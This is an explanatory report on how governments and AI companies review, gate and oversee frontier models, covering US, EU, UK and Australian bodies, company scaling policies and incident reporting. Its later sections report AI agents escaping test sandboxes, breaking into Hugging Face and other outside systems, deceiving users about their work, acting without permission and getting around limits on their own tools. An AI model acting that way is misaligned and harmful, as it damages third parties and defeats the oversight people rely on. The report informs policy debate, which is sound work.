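| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now renamed | None | Operating without a permanent head |
| EU AI Office | Can have a model restricted or withdrawn after release | Operating, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |
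| Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Licenses verifiers; only the Secretary could suspend a model, in an emergency | House bill in committee |
| Energy Department testing programme | No deployment until the developer complies | Senate bill of September 2025, not law |
| Agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration | Could block or reverse a release | Company proposal of June 2026 |
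| Department of Artificial Intelligence | Part of a bill to ban superintelligent AI | Bill of September 2026, not law |

Developers voluntarily let the UK AI Security Institute test their models, so they have little reason to treat it as an opponent. The institute can publish a worrying result or warn ministers, but it has no power to delay a release.

Its American counterpart belongs to the Commerce Department and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* describes a struggling agency. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress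 began asking why.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. The administration was also planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think the centre could gain influence and money by being closer to the president. Both could happen, since a body that gains influence by pleasing the president may find it harder to publish unfavourable findings.

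The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger powers over general-purpose models sold in the EU. Companies do not need permission to release a model, but under the AI Act of 2024, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and companies can challenge them in the EU's Court of Justice. The office also has to encourage the development and use of AI in Europe, so it combines regulation and promotion, two roles that Congress separated for nuclear power.

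In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security the power to license verifiers and receive incident reports. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this official would have 180 days to write rules on the minimum content of developers' safety frameworks, the licensing of verifiers, and which changes to a model or framework are large enough to trigger new duties.

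The bill provides few resources for this work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill establishes the post in a single line among the definitions, with no budget, no special authority to hire experts and very limited power to charge fees. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, although the Senate confirms the department's other under secretaries. An earlier draft would have given the job to the existing testing centre, with $100 million a year for three years and permission to pay technical staff more than the usual government scale. A sponsor could fix all of this with a few paragraphs, but a new office that must first recruit staff would struggle to write three major rules in six months.

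A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would put mandatory AI testing in the Energy Department. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, developers would have to hand over information on request, including a model's code, training data and weights, and could not deploy the model until they complied with the programme. The department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it has experts who already handle dangerous secrets. But it is also the successor to the part of the Atomic Energy Commission that promoted nuclear energy, and it builds large AI systems of its own. Storing several companies' model weights in one place would also attract spies.

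Amodei's essay instead proposed oversight modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Qualified outsiders would test every AI model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. A public agency, or private organisations under government supervision, could do the testing. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. The proposal comes from the head of a company it would regulate, though it would also let officials block that company's releases. The comparison with aviation is weakest on standards. The FAA checks aircraft against detailed requirements that engineers developed over decades of accidents, whereas an AI agency would have a veto before anyone had agreed what a model must do to pass.

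The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes furthest. The magazine Reason reported in November 2026 that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A cabinet department would have more political weight than an office inside the Commerce Department, but it would put AI oversight under a secretary whom the president can dismiss at any time. If Congress later asked the department to promote AI as well, it would face the same conflict between promotion and regulation that the Atomic Energy Commission did.

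Australia may create an AI regulator before the United States does. On 10 November 2026 its government proposed one to enforce compulsory standards for frontier AI companies, including independent evaluation and prompt incident reports. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) notes that a parliamentary committee has since recommended barring regulators from using some of the information in those reports to penalise the company that sent it. This would encourage companies to report candidly, and regulators could still penalise them based on their own investigations. None of these proposals is law yet.

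### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump has so far chosen to coordinate existing agencies instead of creating a new one. On 4 October 2026 he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists its vice chairs as the Pentagon's technology chief and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office.

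The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to answer questions about the government's role, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Its report would therefore be due around 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, the task force asked the president's science advisers to assess risks to cybersecurity and biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. It also agreed to develop ways for AI companies to warn the government about breaches and other failures, and to set up a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* says that members discussed no new laws or rules.

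On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate AI cases. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force will organise criminal and civil enforcement, recommend priorities and write guidance for prosecutors. It will also advise on proposals that promote AI "without burdensome regulation", and it absorbs the work of the group the department formed to challenge state AI laws.

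Clayton argues that the United States already has consumer protection and product liability laws, and agencies to enforce them. Responding to an incident in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing, he said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, 2026). But he is also considering compulsory incident reports. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, one of the vice chairs, told CNBC that the government should be able to verify companies' safety claims.

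Some critics of the administration agree that existing law applies to AI. Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, said that there is no exemption for AI and that officials can already charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous products, according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'*. Such laws need no new agency, and they cover small developers that would fall below any computing threshold. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* describes Hawley's plan to strengthen them by making companies liable for agents they design recklessly and letting prosecutors charge a company that knows its agents can commit crimes but fails to build reasonable safeguards.

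This approach works best when the harm is limited, noticed and traceable to a company. Anthropic could identify its visa applications and help repair the damage. Liability is much weaker against a catastrophe, because the company may not be able to pay and a court cannot undo the harm. The threat of liability can deter carelessness, but product liability law does not require a developer to let officials test a model before release. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, therefore propose two laws, one confirming that consumer protection law applies to AI and another addressing catastrophic risks from frontier models.

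Clayton has also cited aviation as a precedent. "We promoted both aviation and safety at the same time," he said, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The FAA had both duties from 1958, but after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in 1996, killing all 110 people on board, Congress removed the promotion of air travel because it appeared to conflict with safety. The Super Intelligence Force also has both jobs. The conflict would matter more if its members, who now only give advice, began deciding which models companies could release.

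### Expertise and delay

Opponents of an AI agency argue that the government cannot hire people who understand frontier models, because companies pay them several times a civil servant's salary. The American testing centre's troubles support this, and its yearly budget is only about a seventh of the $71 million that METR raised in six months. The British institute has built a team that finds faults in leading models, which suggests that the problem is partly a lack of money and political support. An agency can also leave much of the testing to outside specialists, as long as it keeps enough experts to recognise a bad test.

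Some expertise is hard to find outside government. Officials may have secret intelligence about who is trying to build a biological weapon, and government staff can repeat a private auditor's work without worrying about losing a client. These advantages help answer a question that Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn raised with the Associated Press about what role government testing still has if companies hire their own evaluators.

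Delay is a more serious objection. Amodei writes that a new medicine typically takes seven to eight years to get through regulation. Leading AI companies release new models every few months, so even a one-year review would leave most models out of date before they reached the public. Delay would also postpone any benefits a model could bring, such as helping doctors or finding security flaws. Kupor adds that slowing American companies would not stop other countries from advancing.

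An AI review can take less time than a drug trial, which has to wait to see what happens to patients. Evaluators can start while a developer is still training a model, and a law can set a deadline for the decision. A deadline helps only if the agency has enough staff to meet it, and the law must specify what happens if the agency misses it. Automatic approval would let dangerous models through when an agency is underfunded, while automatic refusal would block safe ones.

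Rules can also become outdated. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Energy Secretary could change that definition only if Congress passed a joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This requirement would keep officials from quietly extending their own power. But the law could fail to cover a dangerous model that a developer trained more efficiently, while covering more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper.

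### Barriers to entry and political misuse

Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. A $20 million review would take 0.1 percent of yearly revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, but 40 percent at one that earns $50 million. Established companies may therefore welcome regulation that keeps rivals out. Hawley objects to letting AI executives write the rules and to exempting their companies from competition law.

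Thresholds reduce this problem, but one based only on computing power can still cover companies that cannot afford the review. The FRONTIER Act's revenue and spending thresholds protect start-ups, but they also leave a small company with a dangerous model under lighter supervision. An agency could charge fees in proportion to revenue instead of exempting small companies from testing.

Officials could also use the power to block a model to punish political opponents or reward friends. If an official found unacceptable risk in a product whose maker had criticised the president, the public would have trouble telling whether the evidence supported the decision. Almost half of Americans already had little or no trust in the government to regulate AI effectively, according to a Pew survey from spring 2025 cited by Schonander and MacCarthy. *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk, We Should Nail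 Them*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, doubts that the kind of political appointee now running several departments would oversee AI well, and prefers to rely on criminal liability and state prosecutors.

Amodei's proposal would limit the blocking power to the four dangers it names and require safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Legislators could also give an agency's leaders fixed terms and divide the seats between the parties, as Congress did at the NRC. That protection has weakened. By law a president may remove an NRC commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but in June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat, without alleging any of these.

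Prosecutors can also choose their targets for political reasons, so relying on existing law does not avoid the danger of political bias. A company can ask a court to overturn a decision against it, but an agency's leniency towards a favoured company is much harder to challenge, because the company will not complain and the public may never learn what the tests found. Publishing the results of government tests, with dangerous details removed, would let outsiders compare how officials treated different companies.

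## Review in stages before development or release continues

An agency that can block a product needs a set time to decide whether to do so. Many industries schedule these decisions at review points called gates. Without a gate, an overseer has to notice a problem and then halt a project that already has customers, staff and funding.

### The parts of a gate

A particular event triggers the review at each stage. The review also needs rules on what evidence the applicant must supply, who decides, what happens if nobody decides in time, and how people can appeal the decision.

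The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, lets a company start testing a new drug on people unless the agency objects, but the company cannot sell the drug until the agency explicitly approves it. Before a trial, the company must send the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trial, and the agency then has 30 days to object. The FDA aims to decide most applications to sell a drug within about a year, but the drug stays off the market if the agency misses that target. The stricter rule for sales makes sense because a trial exposes a small number of volunteers under medical supervision, while a drug on sale may reach millions of people. After a refusal, the company can appeal to more senior officials, ask for a hearing and eventually go to court.

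### How drugs move through clinical trials

Companies test a drug on more people at each phase, as evidence of its safety builds up. BIO, the American biotechnology industry's trade group, worked with two research firms to calculate what share of drugs moved on from each stage between 2011 and 2020.

| Stage | What happens | Share that moved on | Left from 1,000 drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Usually 20 to 100 people take the drug, to find a safe dose | 52% | 520 |
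| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients take it, to see whether it seems to work | 29% | 150 |
| Phase 3 | Often 300 to 3,000 patients take part, usually to compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment | 58% | 87 |
| FDA review | Officials weigh the benefits against the risks | 91% | 79 |

Phase 2 eliminates the largest share of drugs because it is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works. A final review can be strict even if it rejects few applications. The FDA turns down few drugs because companies know what evidence it requires. They drop most failures themselves, sometimes for commercial reasons, and rarely apply without a good case.

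Trials still miss some dangers. If a drug seriously harms 1 patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has a 74 percent chance of including no cases. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a longer trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Because trials can miss such harms, the FDA can require companies to keep studying a drug after approval. Tests of AI models have the added problem that a model, unlike a drug, might act differently because it is being tested.

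### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

Officials can also relax a review requirement for a whole class of work once they know more about it. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how biologists could resume the recombinant DNA experiments they had halted. They proposed matching the containment to the estimated danger. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued guidelines that required researchers to do riskier experiments in better-sealed laboratories, using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside. The guidelines banned some experiments altogether.

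Later experiments tested the feared danger directly and suggested that the usual laboratory strain of bacteria was unlikely to spread or cause disease, even with added genes. The agency began relaxing its rules in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. It published its reasons for each change, so outsiders could check whether the evidence justified the weaker rules.

### What a second gate adds and costs

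Suppose that AI companies submit 1,000 models for review and 100 of them are dangerous. The review stops 80 percent of the dangerous models, but it also stops 15 percent of the safe ones. It lets through 20 dangerous models and 765 safe ones, so the share of dangerous models falls from 10 percent of those submitted to about 2.5 percent of those let through. Of the 215 models that the review stops, 135 are safe.

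Suppose a second gate is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first gate's. It would stop 16 of the 20 remaining dangerous models and let four through. It would also stop about 115 more safe models, so about 650 safe models would pass both gates.

| | Dangerous models passed | Safe models passed | Safe models stopped for each dangerous one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 100 | 900 | – |
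| One gate | 20 | 765 | 1.7 |
| Second gate added | 4 | 650 | 7.2 at the second gate |

The second gate wrongly stops more safe models for each dangerous one it catches, because fewer dangerous models are left to find. It is still worthwhile if letting a dangerous model through does more than about seven times as much harm as wrongly stopping a safe one. The second gate would be easy to justify for a model that could help start a pandemic, but harder to justify for one that gives bad legal advice. If it relied on the same tests as the first gate, it would probably miss the same 20 dangerous models that the first gate missed.

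Appeals and repeat applications can undo much of the protection that staged review provides. A dangerous model with a 20 percent chance of passing a full review would have a 49 percent chance of passing at least once in three attempts, if the developer could resubmit it unchanged and each review were independent. Reviewers should therefore ask what the developer has fixed before they test a model again.

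### How AI companies' own gates work

American AI developers mostly set their own conditions for continuing development or release. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, now in version 3.4, OpenAI has its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Google DeepMind has its Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version dates from September 2025.

| Company | Trigger | Evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
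| Anthropic | A model, or the pace of AI progress, reaches a capability threshold | A risk report every three to six months, with extra analysis for much more capable models | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | A model reaches "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Reports on abilities and safeguards, which an internal safety group reviews | Company leaders, with oversight by a board committee |
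| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a "critical capability level" | A safety case | A corporate governance body |

OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for models with High ability, and during development as well for models with Critical ability. In cybersecurity, Critical roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A critic objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had not specified how sure it must be that the safeguards work.

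Companies' commitments to hold back a risky model are weakest when rivals are close behind. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a clear lead. If all its competitors have strong safety measures, it promises to delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is about to release a similar model, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones.

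Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops alone, the least careful ones may set the pace. This is plausible, but it means that review is least certain to halt development or release in a close race, when the pressure to skip safety work is greatest. As a check, both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report if the company relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already make the world dangerous. Normally, it only informs them after the decision.

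Anthropic's staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. Outsiders have no comparable way to appeal a decision to release a model.

### Thresholds and promises that changed

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define each level of danger, and the safeguards for it, before reaching the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had dropped this promise by May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its third level of protections. Anthropic replied that it had changed the system in October 2024 and that its current policy did define thresholds for the fourth level. Eight days before the release, it had also narrowed the third level's security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. In February 2026 it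 rewrote the policy and removed the general commitment to pause if safeguards fell behind.

Anthropic has also had trouble defining its threshold for automated research. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, AI is plausibly responsible for much of the increase, and further acceleration seems likely. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and better algorithms normally make training 9 times as effective in a year, doubling the speed would make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9), not 18 times.

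Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again on 8 July. The July version excludes cases where AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress is steady or slowing for other reasons. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the models' catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

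On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones. Deciding early helps because by the time faster progress appears in test scores, the research behind it is already finished. But the policy does not require Anthropic to stop at this point. The company plans to log all critical development work, have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour, and publish risk reports that at least one outsider has reviewed.

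OpenAI loosened its conditions for releasing models in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously refused to release any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a "high" risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical" one if a rival had released something similar. The change for high-risk models was smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI also moved political manipulation out of the framework and into its terms of service. It has since included a risk tier for harmful manipulation in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026).

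Some revision is reasonable. Karnofsky (2024), who later joined Anthropic, argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that such commitments are early drafts, because waiting for mature methods could take decades. He suggested that critics focus less on missing rigour and more on how often companies revise their policies and whether they settle open questions. Experience has led to sensible changes. For example, Anthropic stopped requiring a full assessment every three months because the schedule left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

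This defence is weaker for a promise to pause, which was meant to bind the company when keeping it became expensive. The National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules after experiments showed less danger than biologists had feared. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause while its models were becoming more capable, citing competition.

### Gates in use in 2026

Companies held back models in 2026, though not always because of their published thresholds. In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their own software. The company's scaling policy did not require this, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an outside summary of the system card in which Anthropic published the model's test results. Even the July version of the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks.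 On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The restriction gave defenders about two months to find and fix flaws before most attackers could use a model this strong.

OpenAI has a cyber threshold. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited this finding and the break-in at Hugging Face as reasons to strengthen safeguards throughout training. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox.

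The clearest refusal came on 28 September, the day before OpenAI's yearly developer conference, when the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. The model also carried out tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

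OpenAI's formal thresholds cover three kinds of ability, and neither deception nor acting without permission is among them. In this case and that of Mythos Preview, managers stopped a release on their own judgement. This reflects well on those managers, but it gives outsiders little basis for predicting what they will do next time.

The US government has no comparable power to block dangerous AI systems. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei urged in June that President Trump's executive order on AI go further and make testing mandatory.

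### Why a gate at release misses internal use

A developer can use a model for months without releasing it. During that time the model may break out of a test environment, thieves may steal its weights, or staff may use it to build a more dangerous successor. Mint reports that many of the known security incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models that the company never intended to release. A review at release would not have prevented those incidents.

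METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and much of that came from three unreleased models. Staff who used the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. This estimate comes from informal polls and interviews, and a person can finish many small tasks faster without speeding up the whole project by nearly as much.

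Outsiders cannot fully check these findings. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

Some companies have begun to review internal use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August describes a review process that takes place before internal deployment. But the company's policy allows it 30 days to publish an analysis after it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, so staff may already be using the model when the public learns of the danger. Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to some large internal deployments in 2025. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that the separate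 framework Anthropic wrote for legal compliance contains no binding rules on internal deployment.

### Review before training

To catch these dangers, reviewers would have to act before the model exists. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed first requiring developers to notify the government of any planned frontier training run. Later, they would also have to submit a safety case describing the model's expected abilities, their security measures and their testing plans. Eventually a regulator might have to approve the run in advance, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments, and there would be a further check before release.

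Whether a developer needed review would depend on how much computing power it planned to use. Governments could enforce the rule by denying advanced chips to companies that refuse oversight. Belfield expected the burden to be small because only a few companies could afford frontier training, and each would do it once or twice a year. That estimate now looks low, since Anthropic alone finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026.

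The main weakness of review before training is that developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so a reviewer would have to judge a forecast. The reviewer could still check whether the company's security is good enough for the most dangerous model it might plausibly produce. The company could also agree to stop and test at set points during training, so that approval would not depend on a single forecast.

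OpenAI has suggested thresholds based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It calls this its closest approximation of a model's IQ, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient, and the first test would be whether people could still monitor the model. Perplexity is a useful trigger for review because developers can measure it during training. But like computing power, it does not show whether a model can design a pathogen or would deceive its users, so developers would still have to test for both.

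### Waiting periods

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for American legislation. They would apply to training and internal use as well as release:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out mandatory tests.
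3. Each company would have embedded evaluators.
4. Developers would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a more capable model to improve future ones.
5. The government could block training or use if a model's abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, as Infocom describes.

Amodei intends the wait to slow recursive self-improvement. A company that finished a model every 60 days, and needed each one to build the next, would produce about six generations a year. A 60-day wait would cut that to three, and a 90-day wait to between two and three. Anthropic plans to start with only 14 days, which would allow about five. The real slowdown would be smaller, because staff could keep working with older models while they waited.

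Anthropic has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that the company will extend it if its safety and security work is not good enough by January. The delay freed staff for security work, and they helped find and fix more than 18,000 problems in the company's internal systems, though that count does not measure how serious the problems were. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

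Common Dreams collected several criticisms of Amodei's plan. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks the waiting periods are too short and would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to reviewing models case by case because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They fear that companies would continue dangerous work with official approval. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but doubts Anthropic's commitment to them. The only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted would have restricted the government's power to block a model unless catastrophe was imminent.

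Westover and Sheffield's objection applies more to a gate with conditions than to a fixed wait, because a fixed wait does not depend on anyone recognising a dangerous model. But a fixed wait ends on schedule even if the developer has found a problem it cannot fix. Amodei's fifth principle would cover that case if officials can tell whether safeguards have kept up.

### What delay costs

A week's delay can be hard for a company to accept. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help users make biological weapons. Amodei postponed the release while they tested it, even though rivals were preparing their own models and Anthropic was completing a large funding round. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the decision painful, according to Infobae's *El dilema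 de Anthropic* (2025). OpenAI also says that its pause in training in September 2026 hurt its competitive position.

Suppose a two-month review costs the public $2 billion in postponed benefits, and a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm. The review is worth its cost if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points. A review that finds serious faults could easily do that. But if the developer spends the two months waiting to see an overworked official, the public loses the same $2 billion and gains almost no safety.

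The benefit also depends on what rivals do. If one company waits 90 days while another goes ahead with an equally dangerous model, the public faces much of the same risk. A law could make every domestic developer wait, but not those abroad. Amodei argues that tighter controls on chip exports to China would give American companies enough of a lead to wait without being overtaken. The plan's safety would then depend partly on how long those controls keep working.

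## Incident reporting and emergency powers to stop a technology

A developer may discover a danger only after a model has passed every review. Someone then has to report the failure, find out why it happened and, if the danger is serious enough, stop the model. For half a century, American aviation has had a system for learning from failures, while most reporting rules for AI are less than two years old.

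### How aviation learns from failure

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted pilots to report near misses, but few would confess a mistake to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Its analysts may phone the sender for details. They then remove anything that could identify the sender, alert the FAA and airlines to urgent hazards, and add reports to a public database. The FAA cannot use a report to punish its sender, and it normally waives the penalty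 for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes. It began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. Congress made it fully independent from 1975, because an investigator may have to conclude that the regulator was at fault. The NTSB can demand evidence, but it cannot write rules or fine anyone. It publishes its findings, recommends changes, and keeps a public record of how each recipient responds. Recipients have adopted roughly four in five of its recommendations.

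That record puts pressure on the FAA but does not force it to act. In July 1996 a TWA jumbo jet exploded off Long Island, killing 230 people. That December the NTSB recommended that the FAA require protection against explosive vapour in fuel tanks. The FAA did not issue a final rule until 2008.

### Protection from blame and its cost

Denmark's experience suggests that fear of punishment strongly discourages reporting. In the last year that Danish air traffic controllers could be punished for admitting a mistake, they filed 15 reports. A 2001 law then made reporting compulsory and confidential, and barred punishment based on the reports. Controllers filed 980 reports in the next year. Most of the increase surely came from mistakes that would previously have gone unreported. Protection from punishment may not explain all of the change, because the law changed several things at once.

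The drawback is that some careless people escape punishment. A pilot who nearly causes a collision through inattention may keep flying without a suspension. American law also keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, so victims' families have to prove the cause of a crash themselves.

Less accountability is lost when the law protects an employee who reports an incident rather than the company. If an engineer admits to setting up a test badly, colleagues can fix it, and the company is still responsible for any harm. If the report also protected the company, it could escape a penalty by promptly describing its own negligence. California's SB 53 protects safety staff from retaliation when they report a catastrophic danger, without excusing their employer. The Australian proposal to limit how regulators use companies' incident reports would do more to protect the company.

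### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and gained credentials for its internal messaging system. They also took control of part of OpenAI's research network, but OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

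OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using an improvised message board and accessing the internet, neither of which the company had allowed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After the agents caused an outage on 4 July, the security team closed some of the gaps and testing resumed. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board. As with United and TWA, a warning did not reach people who could have used it, though in this case everyone involved worked for the same company.

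The agents broke into Hugging Face between 10 and 12 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents only after another alert on 19 July. It disclosed its role on 21 July and published a technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research published a separate investigation the same day. Their investigation depended on OpenAI's cooperation, whereas the NTSB can demand evidence from an unwilling airline.

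### Anthropic's incidents and the false police tip

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found that three of its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) urged other developers to do similar reviews. Anthropic might not have known to check its records if OpenAI had reported only to a regulator in confidence.

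On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a group of less serious cases. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), its models had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, run commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, accessed restricted data, and got around limits on their own web tools. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judged the impact minimal and did not name the organisations, partly at their request. Withholding the names protects organisations whose systems may still have weaknesses, but makes the company's judgement hard to check.

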